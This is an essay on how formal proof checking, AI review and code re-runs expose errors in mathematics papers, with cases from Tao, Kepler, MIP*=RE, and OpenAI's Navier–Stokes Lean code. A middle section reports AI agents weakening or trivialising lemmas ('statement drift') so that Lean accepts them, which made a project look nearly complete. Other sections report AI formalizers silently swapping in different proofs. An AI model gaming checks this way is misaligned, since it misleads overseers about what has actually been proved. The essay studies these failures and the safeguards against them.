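Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem exposed a gap in the theory of divided powers, which underlies crystalline cohomology, an important tool in number theory and geometry. In ordinary algebra you can divide xⁿ by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In arithmetic modulo 3, where only remainders after division by 3 count, 3! is 6, which equals 0, so x³/3! has no meaning. A divided power structure supplies functions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that behave as x, x²/2!, x³/3!, … would. For instance, x times x²/2 is three times x³/6, so γ₁(x)γ₂(x) must equal 3γ₃(x).

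In the abstract of the talk *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) said that one unexpected consequence of the project was that it had "poked holes" in old mathematics. That phrase could mean anything from a missing assumption to a failed argument, so the divided-power case is weaker evidence than the Morse lemma of how serious such gaps can be.

Two months later, *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) presented the first formalization of the basic theory in any proof assistant. It covers the definitions, the maps between divided power structures, and constructions such as quotients and sums. Anyone who builds on those parts can now rely on Lean-checked proofs.

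### A slip when n is 3

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, found a much smaller error in his own work. *A Maclaurin Type Inequality* (Tao, 2023) considers n numbers and uses sₖ for the average of all products of k of them. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, s₁ is 2, s₂ is (2 + 3 + 6)/3, or about 3.67, and s₃ is 6. By Maclaurin's classical inequality, the sequence s₁, √s₂, ∛s₃ and so on never increases if none of the numbers is negative. In this example, the sequence is about 2, 1.91, 1.82.

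This can fail with negative numbers. For 1 and −1, s₁ is 0 but s₂ is −1, so a small early average doesn't guarantee small later ones. Tao proved instead that two neighbouring averages together limit the size of all later ones.

The slip was in a preliminary step. Tao had a bound with the exponent k/(2(n − k)), where k is 1 or 2. He replaced this exponent with a slightly larger one,

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)),

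because he needed to apply the bound repeatedly and the logarithms then combine neatly. If n is 4 and k is 2, the old exponent is 0.5 and the new one is ½ log 3, or about 0.55, so the swap costs little. But if n is 3 and k is 2, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2/0. The old exponent was 1 in this case, which was harmless. The new one is infinite, and a bound that limits a number to at most infinity is useless.

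In a post on 24 October 2023, Tao (2023) described how he found the error. Lean required a proof that 0 < n − 3, but the only available hypothesis was n > 2. Lean's tactic for such inequalities failed because the hypothesis allows n = 3, the only whole number that satisfies n > 2 but not 0 < n − 3.

Tao had posted the paper earlier that month, so the error stood for a few weeks at most. He first planned to keep the argument for n ≥ 8 and use cruder methods for smaller values. In the corrected paper, he uses the old exponent directly for small n and notes in a footnote that Lean detected the error. Three days after reporting the problem, Tao (2023) announced that he had formalized the repaired argument, at about an hour per line.

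The theorem in the paper states only that the inequality holds with some fixed constant. The Lean proof also gives a value for that constant, 160e⁷ or about 175,000, though Tao says the best possible one is far smaller.

### The Kepler conjecture

People also formalize proofs that nobody has found a serious error in but nobody can fully check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of hundreds of pages of text and a large body of computer calculations.

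The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of referees, who spent years on it. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005 anyway. The 99% figure was the referees' judgment and could not be calculated from the number of steps they had checked.

Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026) in its review of a book about Lean. He started the Flyspeck project to formalize the whole proof, including the calculations that people had been unable to certify. The project took more than a decade. In August 2014, he and his collaborators completed a formal proof in HOL Light and Isabelle, confirming that the theorem was true.

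### AI reviewers and proof assistants on the same work

AI models can now both review and formalize proofs. In two studies where mathematicians tried both on the same work, the errors were in drafts and never reached the finished paper.

In *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, Enomoto (2026) studies collections of modules, which are algebraic objects that break down into basic building blocks. He compares collections that contain every quotient of their members (what is left when part of a module collapses to zero) with collections that contain every submodule (a smaller module inside a larger one). He conjectures that when there are finitely many building blocks, there are equally many collections of each kind for every size. He proves this in several cases, including sizes up to four.

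AI models wrote the first versions of most of the proofs, including Claude Fable 5's for size three and GPT-5.6 Sol's for size four. On 31 July Enomoto asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean. By the next day, the formalization had exposed gaps in the proofs for both sizes that several independent AI reviews had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the proofs, and the results still held.

Reviewers may have found these gaps hard to see because the statements were true, so looking for counterexamples would not have exposed the flawed proofs. Enomoto had tested the conjecture extensively by computer. The largest example had 140 building blocks and about 6.4 billion collections closed under quotients, and the two counts agreed at every size.

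The Lean version also had a fault. A comparison with the manuscript on 9 August showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on hypotheses that weren't in the paper. Further work removed those hypotheses by the next day.

*Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (Xia, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) studies Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Designers of experiments use them to spread treatments evenly. The distance between two rows is the total number of columns that the symbols move from one row to the other. In a perfectly balanced square with n rows, every pair of rows is n(n + 1)/3 apart, and the imbalance measures how much the actual distances differ from that. Perfect balance is impossible when n leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3. Xia and colleagues proved that the imbalance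 is then at least 4n(n − 1)/9, and found squares that reach this minimum for every such n from 4 to 52.

Their AI agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, claimed in its first draft to prove the bound for all Latin squares. But the argument depended on a property of circulant squares, in which each row adds 1 to every symbol in the row above, with the last symbol wrapping around to 0. The agent sent the draft to four AI models for review, and one spotted the problem. The bound was true, and a new proof used only properties that all Latin squares have, such as an even distance between any two rows.

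Formalization caught an error in the recipe for the squares that reach the minimum. The recipe starts from a permutation, meaning an ordering of the symbols, and the draft used the permutation itself where it needed the inverse. The smallest case, n = 4, shows the difference. The ordering 0, 2, 3, 1 satisfies the paper's condition, and its inverse is 0, 3, 1, 2:

```
draft recipe     corrected recipe
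0 2 3 1          0 3 1 2
1 3 0 2          1 0 2 3
2 0 1 3          2 1 3 0
3 1 2 0          3 2 0 1
```

In the draft's square, every symbol moves one column between the first row and the third, so those rows are 4 apart, while the first and second rows are 8 apart. The ideal distance is about 6.7. The imbalance is 32/3, twice the minimum of 16/3. In the corrected square, the distances are 6 and 8, and the imbalance is 16/3. A quick test could easily have missed the mistake, because some permutations are their own inverses. The ordering 0, 1, 2, 3 gives the minimum with either recipe.

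According to Xia and colleagues' detailed account, AI review caught the first of the two errors, although they introduce both as found by formalization. They conclude that review by several models is reliable for criticism but unreliable for new claims. For example, the same models produced a confident claim that a certain construction would have an imbalance growing no faster than n^2.5, but in experiments it grew like n^3.6.

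The first part looks too generous. Only one of the four models noticed the problem with circulant squares, the reviews missed the inverted permutation, and in Enomoto's project several reviews missed two gaps. AI review is still worth running because it's quick and sometimes finds a real fault, but a review that finds no faults is weak evidence that a proof is complete.

### How common are errors in mathematics papers?

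The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has collected some of the only data on this question. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) uses 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for Mathematical Reviews, which reviews articles after they appear. According to Lamport, most of its reviewers don't read the papers closely, but Bergman did.

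Lamport counted a paper as containing an error if a proof or result included an incorrect statement that the author believed, and he tried to leave out typos and mistakes that were easy to correct. By this measure, 28 of the 84 reviews (a third) reported an error, and 11 (13%) reported that a result itself was wrong. Eight of the first 51 reviews reported incorrect results, and in two of those eight, the results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors.

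These figures come from one careful reader and cover only the ring theory papers he happened to review. Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to be very different, but he has no data on them. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample, the true share with wrong results could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 22%.

The classification is also subjective, since it depends on what an author believed. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, which he finds somewhat reassuring. This is weaker evidence of consistency than the equal totals suggest, because he couldn't decide about one review the second time and put it in the category that reproduced his earlier total. He has invited others to classify the reviews independently, which would be a better test.

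Lamport's figure of one third is similar to the share of machine learning papers in which Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker reported a potentially substantive mistake, but the two studies define errors so differently that the similarity may be a coincidence.

You can't calculate an error rate from lists of errors found by formalization, partly because most of the errors are never listed. Eberl thinks it is at most a slight exaggeration to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover some mistakes, gaps or missing cases. He has found many himself, most of them easy to fix. People tend either not to care about such errors or to deny that they are really mistakes, so nobody publishes them. Even when he writes to authors about a more significant problem, he puts the chance of a reply at about 50%.

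The other reason is that people choose what to formalize. Peter Scholze, a number theorist, asked the Lean community in 2020 to check a theorem of his because he wasn't sure of the proof. Slides by Commelin (2023) quote his reasons. The study groups he knew of had all stopped before reaching the proof, and he said he had been "very persuasive even with wrong arguments". Top mathematicians had once accepted his full proof of another conjecture before a fatal mistake was found. The 2020 theorem passed the check, but proofs that worried the mathematicians who wrote them probably contain more errors than average.

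Other projects are biased in the opposite direction. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) describes work on a theorem whose proof experts had studied for three decades and no longer doubted. The effort required also limits which papers get formalized. Tao estimated that formalizing his Maclaurin paper took perhaps a hundred hours over a month, and few people would spend that long on a routine paper by a stranger. These biases have different directions and nobody knows how large they are, so there's no way to correct for them.

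A random sample would avoid the problem. Somebody could pick, say, a hundred papers at random from one year's journals, formalize them and record every repair, however small. This would have been hopelessly expensive until recently. GPT-5.6 Sol took eight days to formalize almost all of Enomoto's paper, so a survey of this kind is starting to look affordable, at least in fields where Lean's library already covers the background. [Formalization has also exposed errors in physics and cryptography, where the same problem of selection arises.]

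### Does it matter if most errors are fixable?

Many mathematicians would say that none of this is very alarming, because formalization mostly finds mistakes in the writing and only rarely in the mathematics. Shchur's and Tao's theorems were true, and the textbook lemma fails only in cases that nobody uses. Mathematicians usually trust a theorem not only because of its written proof but also because they know why it ought to be true, have seen it agree with other results, and expect to be able to fix a faulty step.

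This is largely true, but it's easier to say after the repair. When Gouëzel noticed the inequality on page 829, he couldn't know that the theorem would survive, and the repair required a new argument at a key step. Scholze's earlier proof had also convinced experts, and its mistake was fatal. The known cases may also make errors look more fixable than they are, because someone who gets stuck on a step and can neither repair it nor find a counterexample has little to publish.

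Bergman's reviews also suggest that a substantial minority of errors affect the result and not only its proof, since 11 of the 28 papers with errors (39%) had an incorrect result. The other 17 had faults in their proofs, and Lamport's data don't include how many of those have been repaired.

Calling a paper "correct" can mean that its theorem is true or that its proof works. Between 2012 and 2018, Shchur's article stated a true theorem but did not prove it. Citing the bound would have caused no harm, but reusing the argument in a new setting could have led to a false theorem. The article is now flagged because it has a published correction. A reader or classifier that took the flag to mean "false" would be wrong about the main theorem, which is still true.

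Lamport said in several talks that about a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. In Bergman's reviews, 33% of papers contained an incorrect proof or theorem, but only 13% contained an incorrect theorem.

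## When a formal proof is accepted, has the written paper been verified?

The kernel of a proof assistant checks a formal proof without ever comparing it with the paper it is meant to support. After Lean accepts a proof, a reader of the paper therefore still has to find out:

- whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper
- whether the formal proof follows the paper's argument
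- whether the paper's intermediate lemmas are correct as written.

If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true, and many readers need nothing more. But someone who wants to reuse the argument or cite one of the lemmas needs the written version to be right as well. This matters most when an AI system writes both the paper and the Lean code, because perhaps nobody has worked through either.

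### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Even careful people get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote Lean statements of theorems from 50 papers, reviewed them by hand, and then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, search for mismatches. The models found mistakes in the formalization for 11 papers. For seven others, the paper itself left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. In those seven cases, a literal translation would have matched the printed words but not what the mathematicians obviously meant.

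The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection in Lean, held 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for mistaken formalizations. The number of faulty statements may be lower, since one statement can need several fixes.

If a theorem is formalized incorrectly and the resulting statement is false, every attempt to prove it will fail, and somebody will probably investigate. An incorrect statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a formalizer accidentally adds the hypothesis that a natural number n is less than 0. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about n, including that it is both even and odd.

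Problems like this can affect a whole project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several Lean users who responded. Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any formalized statement without a fatal error. In a book on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion and aren't a systematic count, but they are specific enough to take seriously.

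Meta had mostly relied on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. The team behind the *Annals* statements also used AI checkers, with much better results, but in that case people wrote the statements, the AI looked for faults, and people reviewed what it found. An AI checker's objection is more useful than its approval because it gives a person much more to examine.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

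The written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is perfect. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the small theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a deliberately bad proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean.

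The model returned a correct proof, using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Here is one way to write such a proof:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `ring` tactic checks the factorisation, and the last line uses the fact that the square and x + 1 are both nonnegative. Lean would have rejected the bad factorisation at the second line. But Lean checked only the corrected version, so its acceptance is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

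A model translating a correct written proof into Lean can also replace it with a different proof. In another of their examples, the theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers that stays the same when you swap its rows and columns), then the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A can be nonzero. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. If A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), for instance, the trace is 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the model's.

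Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how such systems work. The system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. The process can therefore show that a theorem is true without showing that the written proof works.

### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened in a far more important case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a paper claiming that blow-up can happen, and Lean code that OpenAI described as formalizations of the paper's results.

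Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns functions on a torus, which you can picture as a square whose opposite edges are joined. It takes a smooth function F whose average is zero and solves the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for a function φ, also with average zero. The lemma then limits the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For every m, the two versions are:

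| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. When m is 0, the paper claims that controlling the first four derivatives of F is enough to bound the size of φ, but the Lean version also requires control of the fifth.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. You can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂) made of two whole numbers. To solve the equation, you divide each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. When that expression is close to zero, as it is for k = (12, −5), where it is about −0.03, the division makes the wave much larger. The paper shows that the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |k|, the size of its frequency.

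If m + 4 derivatives of F are controlled, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of those powers, and the division uses up one more, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies at distance about r from the origin is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and ends with 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite.

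By this count, four derivatives are enough, so the written lemma appears correct, but Lean didn't check it. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of a fifth derivative. F is smooth, so that derivative always exists, which helps explain how a complete proof could use the weaker bound.

In another mismatch, the proofs differ more. Inequality (10.19) is a step towards showing that two solutions of a certain fluid problem must be the same. The paper's bound depends on how much the two velocities differ within a region of radius R. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it's hard to derive either bound from the other. The paper gets its bound by citing an existing theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem together with a different inequality.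 If the paper had misapplied the theorem it cites, the Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't settle whether the written proof is correct, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

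OpenAI's reply is plausible and compatible with the criticism. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and someone still needs to check the paper's proof carefully. Bastounis and colleagues' word "mistranslation" may be too harsh if OpenAI meant only that it had formalized the main theorem. But a reader who sees a paper next to a repository of its formalized "results" could easily assume that the numbered lemmas are included.

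Once Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it took about three minutes to point out each mismatch. Confirming a mismatch by hand took them much longer. They expect that there are more. Based on a preliminary look, they also expect that a similar comparison for OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, would find substantial mismatches.

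### Can any program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. A textbook might take a polynomial p from a long list and define n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then define r = 1/(n + 1) and include the statement that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if n exists.

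Sometimes n doesn't exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, there is a solution for every n, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always works. Lean can still accept a translation of the textbook's remark, because the usual Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In the translation n is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. Nothing in Lean's output would alert the reader that the original remark was about a number that doesn't exist.

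To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to work out whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all polynomials when k is at least 9, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). Such a device could determine whether there is a solution for one particular n, but the translator might have to check infinitely many values of n. The researchers also construct harder and harder versions of the problem, without limit, and on this basis call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

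The theorem is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. It rules out a program that always answers correctly, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none exists, but it doesn't rule out one that sometimes gives up. A cautious translator could refuse to translate "the smallest n such that…" until somebody supplies a proof that such an n exists. It would reject some good texts, but it would not give a wrong answer on this example. Similarly, AI systems prove many theorems even though no program can decide every mathematical question.

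The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatch. Anyone who compares Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code can see that one needs four derivatives and the other five. A likelier cause of the mismatch is that OpenAI's system only had to find a proof that Lean would accept. A stricter test that also compared each lemma with its formal counterpart could have caught it.

An AI system could rewrite the Lean proof as ordinary prose, to be published instead. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would have to check the new prose against the Lean code, which is the same problem in reverse. That's true, but the prose would at least be based on a proof known to be correct.

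### A false alarm about OpenAI's ten results

Faults can also arise when people check an AI system's paper. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from a version of Astra it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

Chapter 6 is about a game in which two players, who can't talk to each other but share quantum entanglement, each answer a question from a referee. If they play n copies of the game at once, their chance of winning all of them shrinks exponentially as n grows. In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) originally reported an error in one of the lemmas, a condition that seemed to be reversed.

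The proof of the lemma picks copies one at a time. If the average chance of losing a remaining copy, given that the players have won the ones already picked, is above some number δ, at least one remaining copy has a losing chance above δ, and the proof picks that one. Each pick multiplies the chance of winning all the picked copies by less than 1 − δ. This chance can never fall below the chance of winning all the copies, so the process has to stop. For example, if the chance of winning all the copies is one half and δ is 0.1, it stops after at most six picks.

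In the version that Sienicki and Sienicki read, the condition was about the chance of winning a remaining copy, so the next line of the proof didn't follow. In their counterexample, the players win both of two copies 95% of the time and lose both otherwise. The average chance of winning is above 0.1, but the chance of losing is not above 0.1 for either copy.

On 25 August they withdrew the criticism. OpenAI's manuscript has a bar over the symbol for winning, which turns it into the symbol for losing. Their software for extracting text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so their counterexample disproved only the garbled version. The lemma was correct, and they have since proved it independently.

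OpenAI's Lean code for Chapter 6 contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. Sienicki and Sienicki compared its main theorem with the written version and found no obvious weakening. They don't identify a Lean version of the disputed lemma, so their audit doesn't establish whether Lean checked it. OpenAI's description of the process makes it likely that Lean did, but a Lean proof can take a different route from the written one, as the Navier–Stokes paper shows.

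A Lean version of the lemma would not have settled the dispute, because the alleged error was in a line of the written proof, not in the lemma's statement. Lean could have accepted a proof with the right condition whatever condition the paper printed, so someone had to check the written proof itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki also organised a wider review of the ten results. By 27 August it had 18 assessments of individual chapters, covering all ten, and no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained. The checks varied in depth, and the two organisers wrote some of the assessments they were summarising. They say that Chapter 8, on the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, most needs further scrutiny.

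### Writing the target first

The simplest protection against a wrong formal statement is to have somebody write the statement before anyone submits a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argued for preparing Comparator-style target files for many open problems. A prover then can't adjust the statement to make it easier to prove, and experts have time to examine it.

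The 50 *Annals* statements now serve as targets like this. By 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. Those who wrote the statements knew of no further mistakes in them since the release. This is encouraging, although a successful proof would not necessarily reveal that a statement is slightly too weak.

Targets work best for famous problems, where many people know what the statement should be. In the discussion Rute started, Timothy Chow, who compiled the early list of errors found by formalization, pointed out that it is much harder to confirm that Lean has checked some lemma in a preprint. Even with an honest and helpful author, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version is the same lemma. Elliot Glazer, another participant, doubted there was better advice for such a referee than to consult a Lean expert.

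Authors could make the referee's job easier by listing each main theorem next to its Lean statement and the definitions it uses. A referee would then have a few pages to read instead of a few million lines. For results that others are likely to cite, the list should also include the lemmas and note any that the Lean proof bypasses or proves in a weaker form. One line recording that Lean had checked Lemma 8.6 with five derivatives would have made OpenAI's paper much less confusing.

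### Keeping thousands of statements faithful

A long formalization contains far too many statements for people to check only at the end. A project to formalize part of the theorem MIP\* = RE shows what it takes to keep the statements faithful to the paper along the way. The theorem implies that a referee who questions two provers sharing quantum entanglement can check answers to problems that no computer can solve in general, including the halting problem.

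The original proof relied on a test of whether the provers' answers come from a single polynomial of low degree, and the analysis of that test had a gap. Mathematicians repaired the theorem with a weaker test. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized the proof that this weaker test works. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days.

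The main danger was what Lu and colleagues call statement drift. When an agent couldn't prove a lemma, it sometimes changed the lemma, for example by adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion. Lean accepted the result, but the original claim was still unproved. Three of their cases show how this can happen:

- One lemma should have produced certain operators, called projectors, close to a given measurement and on the same mathematical space. An early version let the agent supply a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space.
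- The paper proves that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An early version defined the sum as that expression, so there was nothing left to prove.
- Another lemma should have constructed a measurement with particular properties. An early version simply assumed that one existed.

These changes made the project look nearly finished when it wasn't. On 29 April, only one `sorry` remained, in the main theorem. But the project's blueprint, which links each claim in the paper to a Lean statement, still had 114 incomplete entries out of 283. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to as many as ten. The last one disappeared on 23 May.

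Lu and colleagues had AI agents compare every proposed change with the paper and the blueprint before it entered the project. If an agent found a possible error in the paper, it wrote a note with the claim, the obstacle and a possible correction, and a person decided whether to correct the paper or the Lean code. The team also turned recurring mistakes into automatic checks. One looks for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. Another looks for unproved assumptions disguised as ordinary ones. It would have flagged 63 statements on 6 May, but it found none after the team adopted it on 11 May.

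Lu and colleagues sorted all 21,651 review comments and reports by subject:

| Subject | Comments and reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and agreement with the paper | 11,949 | 55.2% |
| Explanation and organisation of the library | 6,998 | 32.3% |
| Software, automated checks and project records | 2,704 | 12.5% |

The largest group includes 3,742 comments on whether the Lean code matched the paper and the blueprint. These figures count comments rather than errors, and several comments can concern the same problem. But more than half of the comments were about matters that the kernel can't fully check, even though it was checking every proof.

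The project produced 25 notes on places where the paper and the formalization disagreed. Some led to repairs in Lean and others to corrections of the published argument. The printed theorem needed two changes to its conditions, and the paper miscalculated how errors accumulate in several steps. In one, it left an error bound unchanged although the result it cited adds a term. The theorem still held, with a better final bound. At the end, one of the mathematicians who wrote the original paper compared the main Lean statement with the published one, and he and the team read through the definitions the Lean statement depends on.

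The team reused its procedures with newer models to formalize another part of the proof in about 300 hours of working time. Thomas Vidick has since used the team's library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem.

### Asking the author

Sometimes a paper can be read in two ways, and only its author knows which is right. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that helps authors formalize their own work. The system first breaks the paper into its definitions and results, and AI reviewers check whether each one is clear and correct. If the context doesn't settle the meaning of a statement, the system stops and asks the author. It also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantially change a main result. It writes the Lean code only after these steps, and links each piece to the statement it represents.

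The system's developers tried it on three of their own papers. Five of the seven results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed some revision. In the paper with seven results, the system also made explicit 94 readings that the text had only implied. Four other points were so unclear that only the authors could settle them.

That paper estimates the effect of a treatment in extreme events. Its central formula requires that treated and untreated people would respond alike within extreme events, but the paper assumed only that they would respond alike overall. An AI reviewer constructed a case where the second condition holds and the first fails. In an event of size W, the people who received the treatment gain W from it. The others would have gained only about 1 from it in a very large event but much more in a mild one, so the two groups respond alike overall. The formula relies on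 the treated people and gives an effect of 3/2, measured as a multiple of the threshold above which an event counts as extreme. The true effect, averaged over both groups, is 3/4.

The authors kept the formula and added the missing assumption and a few others. Lean then accepted all seven results as stated in the revised paper, but most of them did not hold as originally printed. A reader who learns that "the paper" is verified in Lean therefore needs to know which version was checked.

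Authors can publish their verified papers on the project's website, which offers the revised text, the list of problems found and the Lean code. Other researchers can then build on a result without formalizing it again. A registry like this could be very useful if it records which version of the paper Lean checked and which cited results the code assumes. *PaperFormalizer* usually leaves minor cited results unproved to save time, and it lists them in its report. Anyone who reuses a theorem that depends on these results also relies on those assumptions.

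### Should authors have to supply formal proofs?

Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that mathematicians who report results from AI models should have to provide a formal proof. AI-written proofs often contain subtle mistakes, and a formal proof is much easier to check than a long and unfamiliar argument. The Leiden Declaration, a widely endorsed June 2026 statement on AI in mathematics, calls for formalizations only where they are feasible and appropriate. Boldt expects some authors to complain that a stricter rule is unfair because other mathematicians don't face it. He replies that those who use AI have done less of the work themselves and that journals need protection from a flood of quickly generated papers.

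Bastounis and colleagues insist that a paper with a Lean proof should go through the same peer review as any other. Boldt's proposal is compatible with this, because he admits that a formalization can misstate the theorem and also wants a person to understand and explain the argument. A requirement to supply Lean code makes most sense for new AI-generated results in fields that Lean's library covers well. In other fields, it could delay sound work for months while somebody formalizes the background.

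When a theorem has an accepted formal proof, referees who have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper no longer need to check whether the theorem is true. They should spend their time on whether the written argument works and whether its lemmas are safe to cite. If nobody has time for that, the journal could still publish the theorem as verified and label the written proof as unchecked.

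## What does re-running a paper's code and data establish?

Most research has no theorem to formalize. Its results come from data, through code written for one paper, and the closest thing to a proof check is to run that code again. This is a weaker check than Lean's because thousands of people use Lean's kernel and some of them look for bugs in it, while the person who wrote a typical paper's analysis code may be the only one who has read it.

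### From raw data to a printed figure

An executable paper comes with the code, data and computing environment that a reader needs to regenerate its results. The invented study of ten people who slept an average of 8.0 hours is small enough to show all the parts. Suppose the researchers publish that average and a bar chart. Their package could contain a raw data file, a script that cleans the data, a script that computes the average and draws the chart, a list of software versions, and a small file with the numbers printed in the paper. A workflow file connects them. For Make, a tool that programmers have used since the 1970s, it might look like this:

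```make
clean.csv: raw.csv clean.py
	python clean.py raw.csv clean.csv

results.json: clean.csv analyse.py
	python analyse.py clean.csv results.json

check: results.json reported.json
	python compare.py results.json reported.json
```

Each rule starts with the thing to produce, followed by the files it depends on. The line below is the command that produces it. If a reader types `make check`, Make uses these dependencies to clean the data, run the analysis and then compare the new results with the reported ones.

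Someone may correct the raw data after publication, for example by changing the 17 in the sleep file to 7. The code then returns 7.0, and a reader can't tell whether the paper or the file is wrong. An archive that keeps every version of the file would reveal the change. So would a published checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

Scripts often contain hard-coded paths. A script that opens `C:/Users/anna/Desktop/raw.csv` works only on Anna's computer. That's easy to fix, but if Anna deleted two rows in a spreadsheet before she ran the script, nothing in the package records the deletion. In notebooks, which mix code with text and output in one document, the user can run the pieces of code in any order, so a saved result may depend on a piece that the author later changed or deleted.

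The scripts also rely on packages, which are collections of code that other people wrote. A missing package stops the script immediately. A newer version that gives a different answer is worse, because the script still runs. In 2019, the developers of the statistics language R changed its standard function for random sampling, so the same script can pick different people in old and new versions. Listing the exact versions helps, and a container helps more by bundling the code with the packages and system software it ran on.

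Random sampling needs a seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of apparently random numbers. An author who doesn't record the seed can't get exactly the same sequence again. The results of a good analysis should change only slightly with a different seed, but they won't match the original results digit for digit.

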